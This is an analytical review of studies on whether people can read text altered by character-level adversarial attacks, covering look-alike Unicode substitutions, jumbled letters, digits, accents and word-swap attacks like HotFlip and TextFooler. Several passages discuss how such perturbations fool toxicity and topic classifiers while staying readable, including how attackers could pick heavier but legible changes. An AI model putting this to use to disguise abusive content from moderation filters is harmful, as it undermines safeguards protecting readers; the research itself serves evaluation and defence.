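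Collecting four restorations of every sentence is an improvement. If all four people fail, the sentence is probably unreadable, and if only one does, that person was probably careless or unlucky. But Keller and colleagues average over the four attempts and do not report how often people agreed, so readers can't distinguish these cases from the published results.

The 2019 experiment is still the better evidence on look-alike characters, because it tests them alone and at increasing levels. The later study shows that how well people recover sentences depends on the kind of damage, so the 93% figure can't be extended to character-level attacks in general.

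### No replication since

No later study appears to have repeated the sentence-recovery test with people. Several have asked readers about damaged text but used an easier task or measured something else.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), 20 participants judged 94% of samples with character-level damage and some mild word-level changes to be understandable and unchanged in meaning. However, they saw the original next to each sample. Anyone who has just read "access to audit records" can find it in "essacf to tufai rsxrdeo", so these judgements are weak evidence that a reader could work out the original from the damaged text alone.

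*NoisyHate* (2023) used alterations that people had written online, such as "repubLIEcans" for "republicans", so its text is more realistic than that of either recovery experiment. Mechanical Turk workers again saw the clean version alongside the altered one and judged the quality of the altered one. They accepted 88.8% of the sentences with alterations like "repubLIEcans" but rejected more than 30% of those that contained abbreviations or special characters. The researchers attribute this to lost characters, which make it harder to connect the altered sentence with the clean one. If readers have that trouble when they can see the clean sentence, they would probably do worse without it.

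In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people assessed whether prompts with added typos were readable and kept their meaning and key information. The paper treats its highest typo level as a stress test and warns that this much damage may make essential information impossible to recover. Interest in reconstruction itself has moved towards machines. For example, *Word Form Matters* (2025) examines how large language models work out scrambled words internally, and cites the human ability to do so as background.

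## Judgements of legibility for single words

Asking people whether they can read a damaged word is much quicker than asking them to restore a sentence, so researchers can test far more kinds of damage. Seth and colleagues used this method to build LEGIT ("legibility tests"), a collection of 21,660 pairs of perturbed words with people's judgements of which version is easier to read. Unlike the readers in *NoisyHate*, the judges saw only the perturbed versions, so the original could not help them. They did not type the word they thought they saw, so nobody checked whether they had read it correctly.

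The project was a response to guesswork by designers of text attacks, who usually decide for themselves which changes readers can cope with, for instance by assuming that one or two altered characters do no harm. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tests whether chatbots recognise a homoglyph but still relies on the designer to judge whether people can read it.

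### Two versions of a hidden word

Seth and colleagues started from the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of English text and kept the 7,600 with 4 to 14 letters. To protect the annotators, they used a list without swear words and slurs, so LEGIT contains no direct evidence about the words people have most reason to disguise.

Their program's two main settings are n, the fraction of letters it replaces, and k, the rank of the look-alike it uses for each one. If n is 0.5, the program replaces three letters in "meeting", because half of seven is 3.5 and it rounds down. If k is 25, it replaces each of the three with its 25th-nearest look-alike. With VIPER's p at 0.5, by contrast, anywhere from none to all seven letters could change.

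The look-alikes come from a pool of 12,287 Unicode characters from more than 100 scripts. The program ranks them by similarity, either by comparing pixels, much as ICES does, or by using one of two image models, CLIP and TrOCR. In the researchers' own trial comparisons, the pixel method produced words at least as legible as those from the image models.

An annotator saw two versions of the same word side by side, which might look like this:

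> mëetıñg  m∃etłnɢ

Participants chose one of four answers: the left version is more legible, the right one is, both are equally legible, or neither is legible. Both versions appeared in the font that the program had used to compare characters. This kept the test consistent, but the same substitutes may look less similar to the originals in another font.

Seth and colleagues also used the answers to label individual versions as legible or illegible. They labelled both versions legible if the annotator answered "equally legible", and both illegible if the answer was "neither". When the annotator preferred one version, the researchers labelled it legible and left the other out of this part of the data, because the answer didn't show whether the annotator could read it.

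The researchers collected the judgements in three rounds because random settings would have produced many easy choices, such as one between a word with a single accent and a row of unrelated symbols. In the first round, n averaged 0.5 and k averaged 25. In each later round, they used the previous answers to bring the two versions' settings closer, which made the choice harder and produced more words at the boundary of legibility.

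### The annotators and their agreement

The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with over 95% of their work accepted. Seth and colleagues periodically gave them pairs the researchers had already labelled, and removed anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those labels. They kept 150 annotators and excluded 686 who failed the first check, many of whom seemed to be submitting spam.

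About four in five of the people who tried the task failed the check. The check was probably necessary, but it measured agreement with the researchers, so it would also have excluded honest workers who found strange characters harder to read than the researchers did. The remaining 150 may read such text better than the public does.

One person judged each pair in the training set, and three people judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of the test pairs, and exactly two agreed on another 43.6%. All three answers differed for the remaining 7.3%, which the researchers discarded.

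Seth and colleagues take the task to be well defined because at least two annotators agreed on 92.7% of pairs. But if three people chose at random among four answers, at least two would match 62.5% of the time (1 − ¾ × ½). All three agreed on 49.1% of pairs, which is better evidence that the annotators were responding to something real, because all three would match by chance only about 6% of the time.

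Annotators still disagreed about half of the pairs. Some of these disagreements matter little, because an annotator who prefers the left version and one who finds both equally legible agree that the left one is readable. The later rounds were also designed to include more close calls.

### Does the amount of change predict legibility?

Seth and colleagues tested how well various programs could predict the annotators' answers. They scored predictions of whether a word was legible with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the words labelled legible by the program that people could in fact read. Recall is the share of the words people could read that the program labelled legible. F1 is their harmonic mean:

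> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either one is low. The best program was a version of TrOCR, a model that reads text in images, which the researchers trained further on the annotators' judgements. Given a picture of the perturbed word next to the original, it had a precision of 0.914 and a recall of 0.895, for an F1 of 0.905. A simple statistical classifier given only n and k reached an F1 of 0.665.

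| Program | What it has to go on | F1 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "legible" | Nothing | 0.677 | 50.0% |
| Simple classifier | n and k | 0.665 | 74.4% |
| Pixel comparison | Pictures of the old and new characters | 0.845 | 79.0% |
| ByT5-base, a text model | Character codes | 0.889 | 76.9% |
| TrOCR, trained on both tasks | A picture of the perturbed word and the original | 0.905 | 85.8% |

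Predicting legibility from n and k scored no better on F1 than calling every word legible. Seth and colleagues conclude that legibility is not a simple function of these two settings.

The F1 scores probably exaggerate the difference, though. Always answering "legible" scored 0.677, which implies that 51% of the test words were legible. But at least 56% were, since 2,650 of the 4,774 test words had won a comparison and therefore counted as legible, and the trained models' scores imply about 70%. At 70%, always answering "legible" would score 0.82. The two weakest programs seem to have been tested on a different mix of words from the others, so comparing 0.665 directly with 0.905 isn't quite fair.

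The ranking results avoid this problem, because guessing always gets half of the pairs right. On this task, n and k raised accuracy from 50% to 74.4%, compared with 85.8% for the model that saw the word. Pixel comparison was only a few points better than n and k.

The three rounds also made the settings look less informative than they are. If two versions have almost the same n and k, those numbers can't be used to distinguish them. The amount of change would presumably predict legibility better in a collection that ranged evenly from one accent to complete replacement.

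Even so, legibility depends on much more than the amount of change. Both versions of "meeting" above have three replaced letters, but one is much easier to read. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a study of software that detects spoken keywords, replaces 13 of the 20 characters in "the bridge is closed" with homoglyphs that are almost indistinguishable from the original letters.

The choice of a single replacement letter can also affect how well people recognise a word. *Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification* describes experiments in which people saw a misspelled word very briefly and then had to recognise the correct one. "Dentjst" and "dentgst" are both one edit away from "dentist", but "dentjst" helped people recognise "DENTIST" more, since a "j" looks more like an "i" than a "g" does.

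The rank k partly reflects this, but it is a position in a list, not a measure of similarity. The 25th match for a round letter such as "o" may still look close, while the close matches for a letter with a more unusual shape may end much earlier in the list.

### Limits on the number of edits

Many attacks limit how many characters they change, on the assumption that this keeps the text readable. Some allow only one or two edits per text. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests models that score other models' answers, includes a transformation that substitutes one random character in 30% of the words.

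Such a limit allows the one edit that turns "man" into a different word, "ban", but rules out the 13 homoglyphs in "the bridge is closed", which people can still read. A filter tested only on lightly edited text may look safer than it is, because attackers can use heavier changes that remain readable. In Seth and colleagues' tests, perturbations that their model had classified as legible reduced a toxicity classifier's performance more than VIPER's did.

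A limit on the number of replaced letters makes more sense when the substitutes all come from the same list. Replacing fewer letters should then usually leave a word easier to read, and the ranking results support this. But a limit that works for accented letters may be useless when the substitutes are symbols.

An attacker or tester could use the trained model in place of a limit, but this would not guarantee readable text. The model's precision was 0.914, so people could not read about 9% of the words it passed. If such errors were independent, a ten-word message would have a 41% chance of containing no illegible word (0.914¹⁰), although context might help people read some of the illegible words. The model also does worse on heavily perturbed words, where a reliable prediction would be most useful. Its F1 fell to 0.726 when more than 40% of the letters had changed.

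### Confident misreadings

A person who sees "ban" where the original was "man" will call it perfectly legible. In LEGIT, such a substitution would count as a success even though the original meaning was lost. Seth and colleagues excluded three-letter words because a bad substitution in a very short word often produces another real word.

The minimum of four letters reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Harris, Rich and Rigby note in *Contextual constraint and lexical competition* that changing one letter turns "page" into "wage", "sage" or "rage", but that "ghost" has no such neighbours. Longer words can have them too. *Eye Movement Measures of Within-Language and Cross-Language Activation During Reading* lists "house", "Norse" and "worse" among the neighbours of "horse". A program that picks substitutes by appearance might well replace the "h" in "hear" with a character that looks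 like "b", and an annotator would then read "bear" without hesitation.

LEGIT's data can't show how often this happened. Asking annotators to type the word for a small sample of pairs would have given an estimate. Seth and colleagues ran a recovery test on 1,000 words that annotators had found legible, but they tested GPT-3, a language model, rather than people.

Showing two versions of a word together may have prevented some misreadings. If one version looks like "bear" and the other like "hear", an annotator may realise that at least one reading is wrong. But it can also make a word seem more legible than it is. An annotator who recognises the word from the clearer version can decipher the other more easily, and so may call both legible even if they could not have read the less clear one alone.

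The meaning of a preference is also uncertain. The instructions told annotators what to do if they could read both versions or neither, but not what to do if they could read only one. An annotator who could read neither might have clicked on the slightly clearer version instead of "both unclear". LEGIT would then record an unreadable word as legible.

### Words without a sentence

Seth and colleagues describe LEGIT's estimates as a lower bound on legibility, because a sentence usually helps people work out a damaged word. They left out context so that any word they counted as legible would be legible anywhere. *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* cites evidence that people also identify words with swapped letters more easily in meaningful sentences than alone.

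On average, then, the claim is plausible, but a sentence can lead a reader to the wrong word. In *Word Misperception, the Neighbor Frequency Effect, and the Role of Sentence Context*, Slattery found signs that readers sometimes mistake a word such as "birch" for the more common "birth", and that this depends strongly on whether "birth" fits what came before. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read aloud sentences whose beginnings favoured the more common of two similar words. Participants misread the rarer word as the common one 6% of the time and made the opposite mistake 1% of the time.

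Those experiments used unaltered letters. If a look-alike character makes "brunch" even slightly more like "branch", a sentence about a tree could lead readers to misread it as "branch". So a word that is legible alone is not necessarily legible in every sentence.

The estimates may not be a lower bound on correct recovery. Missing context makes them too low, but confident misreadings and help from the second version make them too high. Without typed answers, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

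### Is DCES text hard to read?

Seth and colleagues write that perturbations from DCES, VIPER's source based on Unicode descriptions, become "very hard to read" at higher n. But Eger and colleagues' annotators restored at least 93% of the characters at p = 0.8 and found DCES easier than ICES.

The two statements rest on different kinds of evidence. The remark about DCES is the researchers' own impression from comparing DCES with their method on online comments, and LEGIT's annotators did not judge any DCES words. The researchers illustrate the remark with a single paragraph, in which n is 1.0 and the program has replaced every letter it could.

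That is harsher than anything in the 2019 experiment. At p = 0.8, the shutdown sentence would keep around ten of its 52 letters, which could help a reader guess the rest. The printed paragraph also contains the abbreviations "UB" and "SUNY", which are hard to guess without knowing the universities they stand for.

Context may help explain why single words in LEGIT could be harder to read than the same words in a sentence. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, Massol and Grainger (2025) showed people four French words for half a second and asked them to name one of the letters. People got 91.8% right when the words formed a sentence and 85.3% when the same words were in scrambled order. Context can't account for the disagreement about DCES, because both teams looked at running text.

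Those letters were undamaged, and the benefit could be greater for perturbed text. Sciuto, Milligan and Schotter report in *Visual Quality and Lexical Quality Reduce Readers’ Reliance on Sentence Context* that readers rely more on prediction when the visual input is poor. But at p = 0.8 the surrounding words are damaged too, which could reduce the benefit.

A comparison between LEGIT and the 2019 results also has to account for how closely the substitute characters resemble the originals. In LEGIT's first round, the average replacement was the 25th-nearest look-alike, while VIPER uses no more than 20 neighbours. The two programs draw on different pools of characters, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but equal values of n and p clearly don't mean equal damage.

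The task matters because people can recover 93% of a sentence's characters and still get many of its words wrong. In the shutdown sentence, 93% accuracy allows about five wrong characters. If each is in a different word, five of the sentence's 13 words and numbers are wrong. Many people would call a sentence very hard to read if they stumbled over every third word, even if they had recovered 93% of its characters.

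Effort differed even more. LEGIT's annotators typically took 30 to 45 seconds for a batch of 20 pairs, or about two seconds per pair, including the click. They earned an average of 12 cents a batch, so working faster increased their hourly pay. Two seconds is enough to judge whether a word is recognisable at a glance, but hardly enough to puzzle it out. Eger and colleagues mention no time limit, and their annotators could return to a difficult word after reading the rest of the sentence.

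Effort is probably the most important of these explanations because it could reconcile the two teams' findings. Someone can find a text very hard to read and still restore nearly all of it. The evidence is indirect, however, because Eger and colleagues did not publish reading times and Seth and colleagues did not ask people to restore DCES text.

An experiment could settle the question by showing the same people DCES sentences at p = 0.8 and p = 1.0, asking them to rate each one at a glance and then restore it, and timing them. If they called the sentences illegible but restored them after a minute's work, effort would explain the clash. If recovery fell sharply between 0.8 and 1.0, the few letters left unchanged at 0.8 would explain it better.

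## What reading research adds: context, letter position and time

People can restore a damaged sentence partly because English is predictable. Someone who has read "The meeting starts at n" hardly needs the rest of the last word. This predictability is called redundancy. The mathematician Claude Shannon measured it in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess letters.

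Matt Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology describes one of the experiments. The text came from a book about Thomas Jefferson, reduced to 26 letters and the space. The guesser saw 100 characters and guessed the next one until they got it right, using a dictionary and tables of common letter combinations.

The number of guesses puts limits on the entropy H, the average information in each character. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If pᵣ is the share of characters that take r guesses, then:

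> Σ r (pᵣ − pᵣ₊₁) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ pᵣ log₂ (1/pᵣ)

Suppose someone guesses 80% of the characters correctly on the first try, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. The formula gives an H between 0.48 and 0.92 bits. If all 27 characters were equally likely and the earlier text gave no clues, H would be log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits.

Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit of information per letter, which makes it roughly 75% redundant. An earlier estimate, based on patterns of at most eight letters, gave 2.3 bits and a redundancy of about 50%. Much of the predictability therefore comes from phrases and sentences rather than from spelling habits such as the "u" after "q".

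A redundancy of 75% means that an ideal code could store the text in about a quarter of the space, not that readers can do without any three letters in four. Deleting even half the letters by a fixed rule is likely to leave ordinary text very hard to read. In one experiment, six people restored an average of 93% of a phrase that had lost about half its characters, FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN. But the phrase was a proverb, "fact is stranger than fiction", which was probably easier to restore than most sentences would be.

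Redundancy also varies within a sentence. A digit that could be anything from 0 to 9 carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), while the average letter carries about one. This is why the figures in the shutdown sentence are so hard to recover.

Someone restoring a perturbed sentence can use the text that comes after a changed character, which Shannon's guesser couldn't see. Each look-alike is also a clue to the letter it replaced. But Shannon's guesser could trust all 100 preceding characters.

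### Letters, word shape and context

Letter guessing doesn't show how quickly people can use context while they read. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, measured reading speed while they damaged the text of a bestselling murder mystery in different ways:

- They scrambled the order of the words, which removed the sentence context.
- They alternated capitals and small letters, as in "mEeTiNg", which removed the familiar shape of each word.
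- They swapped letters for similar ones, so that "meeting" might become "mcotirg". People could not tell these substitutes from the originals out of the corner of the eye, so the overall shape of the word survived while the letters themselves became unreliable.

Eleven fluent readers, including Tillman, saw the words one at a time in the same spot on a screen. After every six words they said what they had read, taking as long as they liked. A program adjusted the speed of the display until the reader got 80% of the words right.

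| What the researchers damaged | Average speed, words per minute |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 401 |
| Word shape | 339 |
| Context | 291 |
| Word shape and context | 250 |
| Letters | 135 |
| Letters and context | 93 |
| Letters and word shape | 91 |
| All three | 50 |

Pelli and Tillman found that a simple sum fits these speeds well:

> reading speed = L + W + S

Letters (L) contributed an average of 245 words per minute to reading speed, or 62% of the total. Word shape (W) contributed 64 (16%), and sentence context (S) contributed 87 (22%). The sum of the three typically differed from the measured speeds by about 22 words per minute.

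The condition that damaged only the letters resembles a timed recovery task. Pelli and Tillman told readers that every substitute would look like the letter it replaced, and asked them to say the original word. Even so, the look-alike letters cut reading speed by two thirds, from 401 words per minute to 135. The damage was fairly mild, because some letters had no substitute and others stayed the same by chance. When the researchers replaced every letter that had a substitute, people in some conditions could not reach 80% accuracy at any speed.

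According to Pelli and Tillman, each source of information adds the same number of words per minute whether or not the others are available. Their averages support this claim better for word shape than for context. Scrambling the word order slowed reading by 110 words per minute when the letters were intact (401 to 291), but by only 42 when they were damaged (135 to 93). Pelli and Tillman consider the discrepancy too small to matter, and it just misses statistical significance once they correct for the number of tests.

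When the same speeds are converted into time per word, however, context saved more time with damaged letters than with intact ones. It saved about 200 milliseconds a word with damaged letters (645 down to 444) and about 57 with intact letters (206 down to 150). That fits the finding by Sciuto and colleagues that readers rely more on prediction when the print is poor. Even with context, a word with damaged letters still took about three times as long to read as an intact one.

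These speeds are higher than the typical everyday reading speed of about 250 words per minute because the words flash in one place, so people don't have to move their eyes, and because people are allowed to get one word in five wrong. One of the eleven also read printed pages. She was slower on paper, but letters, shape and context contributed in similar proportions.

### Jumbled letters

In September 2003, a message spread across the internet claiming that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. Its words were jumbled but easy to read, and it credited the claim to researchers at Cambridge University. Matt Davis, who studied language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had never heard of any such research.

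Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim on 30 students at the University of Durham. The students read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. In the jumbled sentences, the researchers swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, or about 40% of all words.

| Letters jumbled | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Fixations that went back |
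|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | | 10.4 | 15.0% |
| Inner | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 17.5% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 21.5% |

A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, and in this experiment it lasted about a quarter of a second. Jumbling made people pause more often and for longer. When the beginnings of words were wrong, people also looked back more often at earlier text.

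Rayner and colleagues point out that these figures understate how much a jumbled word slows reading, since most of the words were intact. At 255 words per minute, a word takes 0.24 seconds. If the intact words took no longer than usual, each word with a jumbled beginning took about a third of a second longer, which more than doubles its reading time.

The students still answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half said they hadn't understood a few words. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that jumbling did little harm.

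Jumbling moves letters but doesn't replace them, so it provides indirect evidence about look-alike characters. The jumbled word "rpoblem" still contains all seven letters of "problem", whereas a word perturbed by ICES may be missing several of its letters. The effect of letter position probably applies more directly. VIPER is as likely to change the first letter of a word as any other, so at p = 0.8 it replaces the first letter of four out of five words that begin with a replaceable letter.

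The internet message was also unusually easy to read. Davis notes that 8 of the 15 words in one of its sentences were unchanged, mostly short ones such as "the" and "and" that show the grammar. The text was predictable, and none of the jumbled words spelled another word. Davis also jumbled a news headline by the same rule, and its "magltheuansr" is much harder to recognise as "manslaughter". Some sentences can't be resolved when their inner letters are jumbled. For example, "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, or seraphs with pintos and petals. In the 2021 experiment, crowdworkers had even more trouble when the first and last letters moved too.

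Davis adds that a jumbled text may feel much easier or harder to read than eye tracking would suggest. The same caution applies to the judgements in LEGIT, because an annotator may correctly call a word legible but still read it more slowly than usual.

### Letters replaced by other letters

An older experiment, Rayner and Kaiser's from 1975, is closer to a visual perturbation because it replaced letters. Rayner and colleagues summarise the results:

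| Position | Look-alike letters | Reading time | Dissimilar letters | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | pncblem | 2 times normal | prkylem | 3 times normal |
| End | problnc | 2 times normal | problky | 3 times normal |
| Beginning | qroblem | 2.5 times normal | fyoblem | 4 times normal |

Resemblance helped readers a great deal, but even look-alike letters at least doubled reading time. Jumbling the inner letters of words added only about 12%.

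Comprehension suffered in every condition except the one with look-alike inner letters, as in "pncblem", where people took twice as long as normal. A recovery task with such text and no time limit could easily produce a low error rate and no sign of the extra effort.

Resemblance also helps when readers glimpse a word before their eyes reach it. Larson's *The Science of Word Recognition* describes an experiment in which people read a sentence containing the word "chart". A computer sometimes showed different letters in its place, then corrected them while the reader's eyes were jumping towards the word. People then looked at the word for 210 milliseconds if the preview had been correct, 240 if it had been "chovt", which has a similar outline, and 280 if it had been "chyft", which doesn't.

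### Digits and symbols used as letters

The substitutes in those experiments were ordinary letters, which can mislead a reader in a way that a "4" or a "€" may not. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, tested digits and symbols with masked priming. A row of hash marks appeared for half a second, followed by a prime for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to notice. A string of capital letters then appeared, and the participant pressed a button to show whether it was a real word. People answer faster if they have already begun to recognise the word from the prime.

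The 240 words were Spanish and had six to eight letters. In each one the researchers replaced at least three letters, using 4 for A, 3 for E, 1 for I and 5 for S, or symbols such as € for E and $ for S. None of the participants had previous knowledge of this style of writing. In the second of two experiments, 24 students took the following times to recognise a word such as "MATERIAL":

| Prime | Average response, milliseconds |
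|---|---|
| The word itself | 558 |
| Letter-like symbols | 556 |
| Letter-like digits (M4T3R14L) | 563 |
| Symbols unlike the letters | 581 |
| Digits unlike the letters (M6T2R76L) | 599 |
| Other letters (MOTURUOL) | 607 |

The differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, so "M4T3R14L" prepared people for the word about as well as the word itself did. Primes with wrong letters worked worst. Perea and colleagues attribute this to competition from other words that a wrong letter brings to mind, whereas a meaningless symbol is closer to a gap.

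Participants responded to an unaltered word that followed the word written with digits, and they never had to read the digit word itself. The 5-millisecond difference between 558 and 563 therefore doesn't measure the extra time needed to read a word written with digits. The result shows that the visual system can quickly treat a "4" as an "A", but it doesn't show how long a sentence full of such words would take to read.

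When people silently read whole sentences containing words like "SECRE74RY", letter-like digits slowed them more than letter-like symbols, especially at the beginning of a word. The priming experiments had found no reliable difference between the two, so an effect can evidently appear in normal reading even if it doesn't show up when a word is flashed for 50 milliseconds.

Words may be harder to recognise when letters are replaced by look-alike letters than by look-alike digits. In *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013) used digits and letters that resembled the originals equally well. The prime "484NDON" helped people recognise "abandon" more than "676NDON" did, but "HRHNDON" was hardly better than "DWDNDON". They suggest that because "H" is itself a letter, it competes with the "A" it replaces.

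Other experiments have found a benefit from look-alike letters. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable* cites work in which "obiect" was a better prime for "OBJECT" than "obaect". Those primes changed a single letter inside the word, while "HRHNDON" changes the first three, so the results may differ because the primes leave different amounts of the word intact to help readers correct the wrong letters. This suggests that one ICES swap, such as "h" to "b", is fairly harmless in a long word, but several together are not.

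### Accented letters

DCES and ECES mostly add marks to letters, and the evidence suggests that these marks barely slow readers down. *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš* (Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch, 2023) cites two experiments on the effect of a single accent foreign to the language. French readers took about 11 milliseconds longer to categorise a word like "chēval" than "cheval" (horse). In an English priming experiment, seeing "clóck" first sped up responses by 7 milliseconds less than seeing "clock" first.

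At 255 words per minute, an extra 11 milliseconds on every word would reduce reading speed by only about 4%. The comparison is rough because categorising single words isn't the same as reading a text, and a heavily perturbed word has more than one accent.

Duñabeitia and colleagues tested heavier decoration by showing 44 Spanish students five-letter words such as "amigo" (friend), either clean or with marks on at least three letters ("ãmîgô"). In the marked words, two thirds of the letters had a mark on average, about what ECES would produce at p = 0.67. Each word stayed on the screen for 750 milliseconds. Two letters then appeared, and the student chose the one that had been in the word.

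The students took 690 milliseconds to choose after a clean word and 688 after a decorated one. Their error rate rose slightly, from 4.0% to 5.3%. With invented words such as "agimo", it rose by a similar amount, from 6.3% to 7.8%.

Accents did no more damage to invented words such as "agimo" than to real words such as "amigo", so readers seem to recognise accented letters directly, without relying on their knowledge of the word. They should therefore be able to read an accented surname or product name they have never seen before. They are much more likely to misread unfamiliar names written with look-alike letters, because those letters force them to rely on vocabulary and context.

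The response times are weak evidence that accents don't slow reading, because the two letters appeared only after the word had been on display for three quarters of a second, about three times as long as a normal fixation. If the accents slowed a student by 100 milliseconds, that delay could easily have passed before the choice began. Spanish readers are also used to accents, and about 41% of the marks in the experiment were of types that Spanish uses, although often on the wrong letter.

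In priming experiments with Serbian Cyrillic, *Are letter features weighted asymmetrically during the early moments of lexical access* found that adding a feature to a letter slowed recognition, but omitting one did not. An accent is an added feature, so there is some reason to expect accents to slow reading slightly, even in a familiar alphabet.

### Slow readers with low error rates

The 2019 experiment did not record how long people took, and people can be more accurate when they read more slowly. Pelli and Tillman found that readers had to slow down as the number of words they had to get right increased. Two kinds of text can therefore have similar error rates even if one takes far longer to read.

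Typing makes the extra time even harder to see. The 13 words of the shutdown sentence take about three seconds to read at 255 words per minute, and about nine at a third of that speed. Typing them at 40 words per minute takes about 20 seconds, during which an annotator can keep looking back at the sentence. The total task time might therefore hardly show whether the annotator read the sentence fluently or with difficulty. Timing the interval before the first keystroke would help a little, but showing the sentence only briefly or tracking eye movements would be a better test.

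None of these reading experiments used VIPER's output, but they suggest that its sources differ in how much effort readers need as well as in how accurately they read. ECES probably slows people only slightly. ICES sometimes swaps in a different letter, and people in experiments with such swaps took two or three times as long as normal to read the text. The annotators therefore probably reached their 93% or better by reading some sentences almost normally and deciphering others.

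The delay matters more to an attacker when the message is long. At half the normal reading speed, a five-word insult takes about one second longer to read, and the victim will probably understand it before deciding whether to read it. A 500-word article takes two minutes longer, and its readers can stop at any point.

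## Whether readers notice the change and still judge the text the same way

A recovery score doesn't measure whether readers noticed the changes or whether they would still judge the text the same way. Other experiments have tested both directly, by having people label altered texts or say whether the texts look altered.

### Misspelled news

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a program that sorts news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The method estimates how much each possible character change would increase the program's error and picks the most damaging ones. The program filed an item about "a mood of optimism" in Soweto under world news, but changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", made it choose science and technology with 95% confidence.

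For the human test, the researchers picked 600 items that the program had classified correctly, 150 from each topic. They altered 300 of them so that the program got every one wrong. At least three Mechanical Turk workers then chose a topic for each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

The loss of 1.78 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. With about 900 judgements on each side, a difference in average accuracy would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so the true loss could be nothing or nearly 5 points.

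In the main tests, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of an item's characters, or about eight in an item of 200. Most changes replaced one character with another, which didn't have to look similar. If people can still recognise the topic when "d" becomes "P", they should have little trouble when "d" becomes "ď".

Readers can easily recognise a topic from a few intact words, though, so the result is weaker evidence about labels that depend on a single word, such as whether a comment is abusive.

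Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't ask whether the workers noticed the changes, but many probably did. The attack could change a word only if the result was not in the program's vocabulary. This rule protects the meaning by preventing changes such as "man" to "ban", but it also means that nearly every change leaves a visible misspelling.

### Nine ways of swapping words

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same people both questions. Their survey of 378 adults used nine attacks that replace whole words, often with near-synonyms, and did not include look-alike characters. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words, each labelled positive or negative.

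Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones, one at a time. The unaltered reviews were not the originals of the altered ones, so nobody could compare two versions of the same review. Participants labelled each review, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Texts | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered |
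|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Participants labeled 71.86% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The drop was statistically significant for the last five attacks in the table. On reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both attacks use a language model to find a word that fits the gap, and that word can reverse the meaning, since "awful" fits "The film was ___" as well as "great" does.

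People mislabelled 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the effect by concluding that the attacks changed how people understood all of the mislabelled altered reviews.

Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The second figure shows how often people suspect an unaltered review when a survey asks them to look for tampering. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant would presumably suspect fewer of either kind.

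When participants suspected a review, they marked the words they thought the computer had changed, and found 45.28% of the changed words. In a later part of the survey, they knew exactly how many words had changed and found 52.38%. People picking at random would have found about 25%, because the attacks had changed about a quarter of the words in those reviews on average.

Across the nine attacks, how well an attack preserved the label was almost unrelated to how well it escaped notice (the correlation between the table's two columns is about 0.1). Kuleshov hardly changed the labels, yet participants suspected 63.9% of its reviews. BAE changed the labels severely but raised less suspicion than any attack except FGA. The comparison is slightly uneven because FGA and IGA could change at most 20% of the words, while the others could change up to 40%, and participants suspected a review more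 often when more of its words had changed.

Fluency in English made no clear difference to the labels. It did affect suspicion, but suspicion did not rise steadily with fluency. People with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered reviews, native speakers 57.0% and people with limited proficiency 54.8%.

### Seeing both versions

Readers can give a text the same label even when they think it has changed a good deal. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed Mechanical Turk workers original reviews next to versions altered by TextFooler, one of the nine attacks above. The workers rated each pair from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different").

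The average rating was 2.94 for 603 film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 customer reviews. Workers rated only 17.08% of the film reviews and 9.77% of the customer reviews as very close. Yet in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people labelled reviews altered by TextFooler correctly almost as often as unaltered ones. The two studies used different reviews, but the contrast makes sense because a negative review can lose much of its detail and still be negative.

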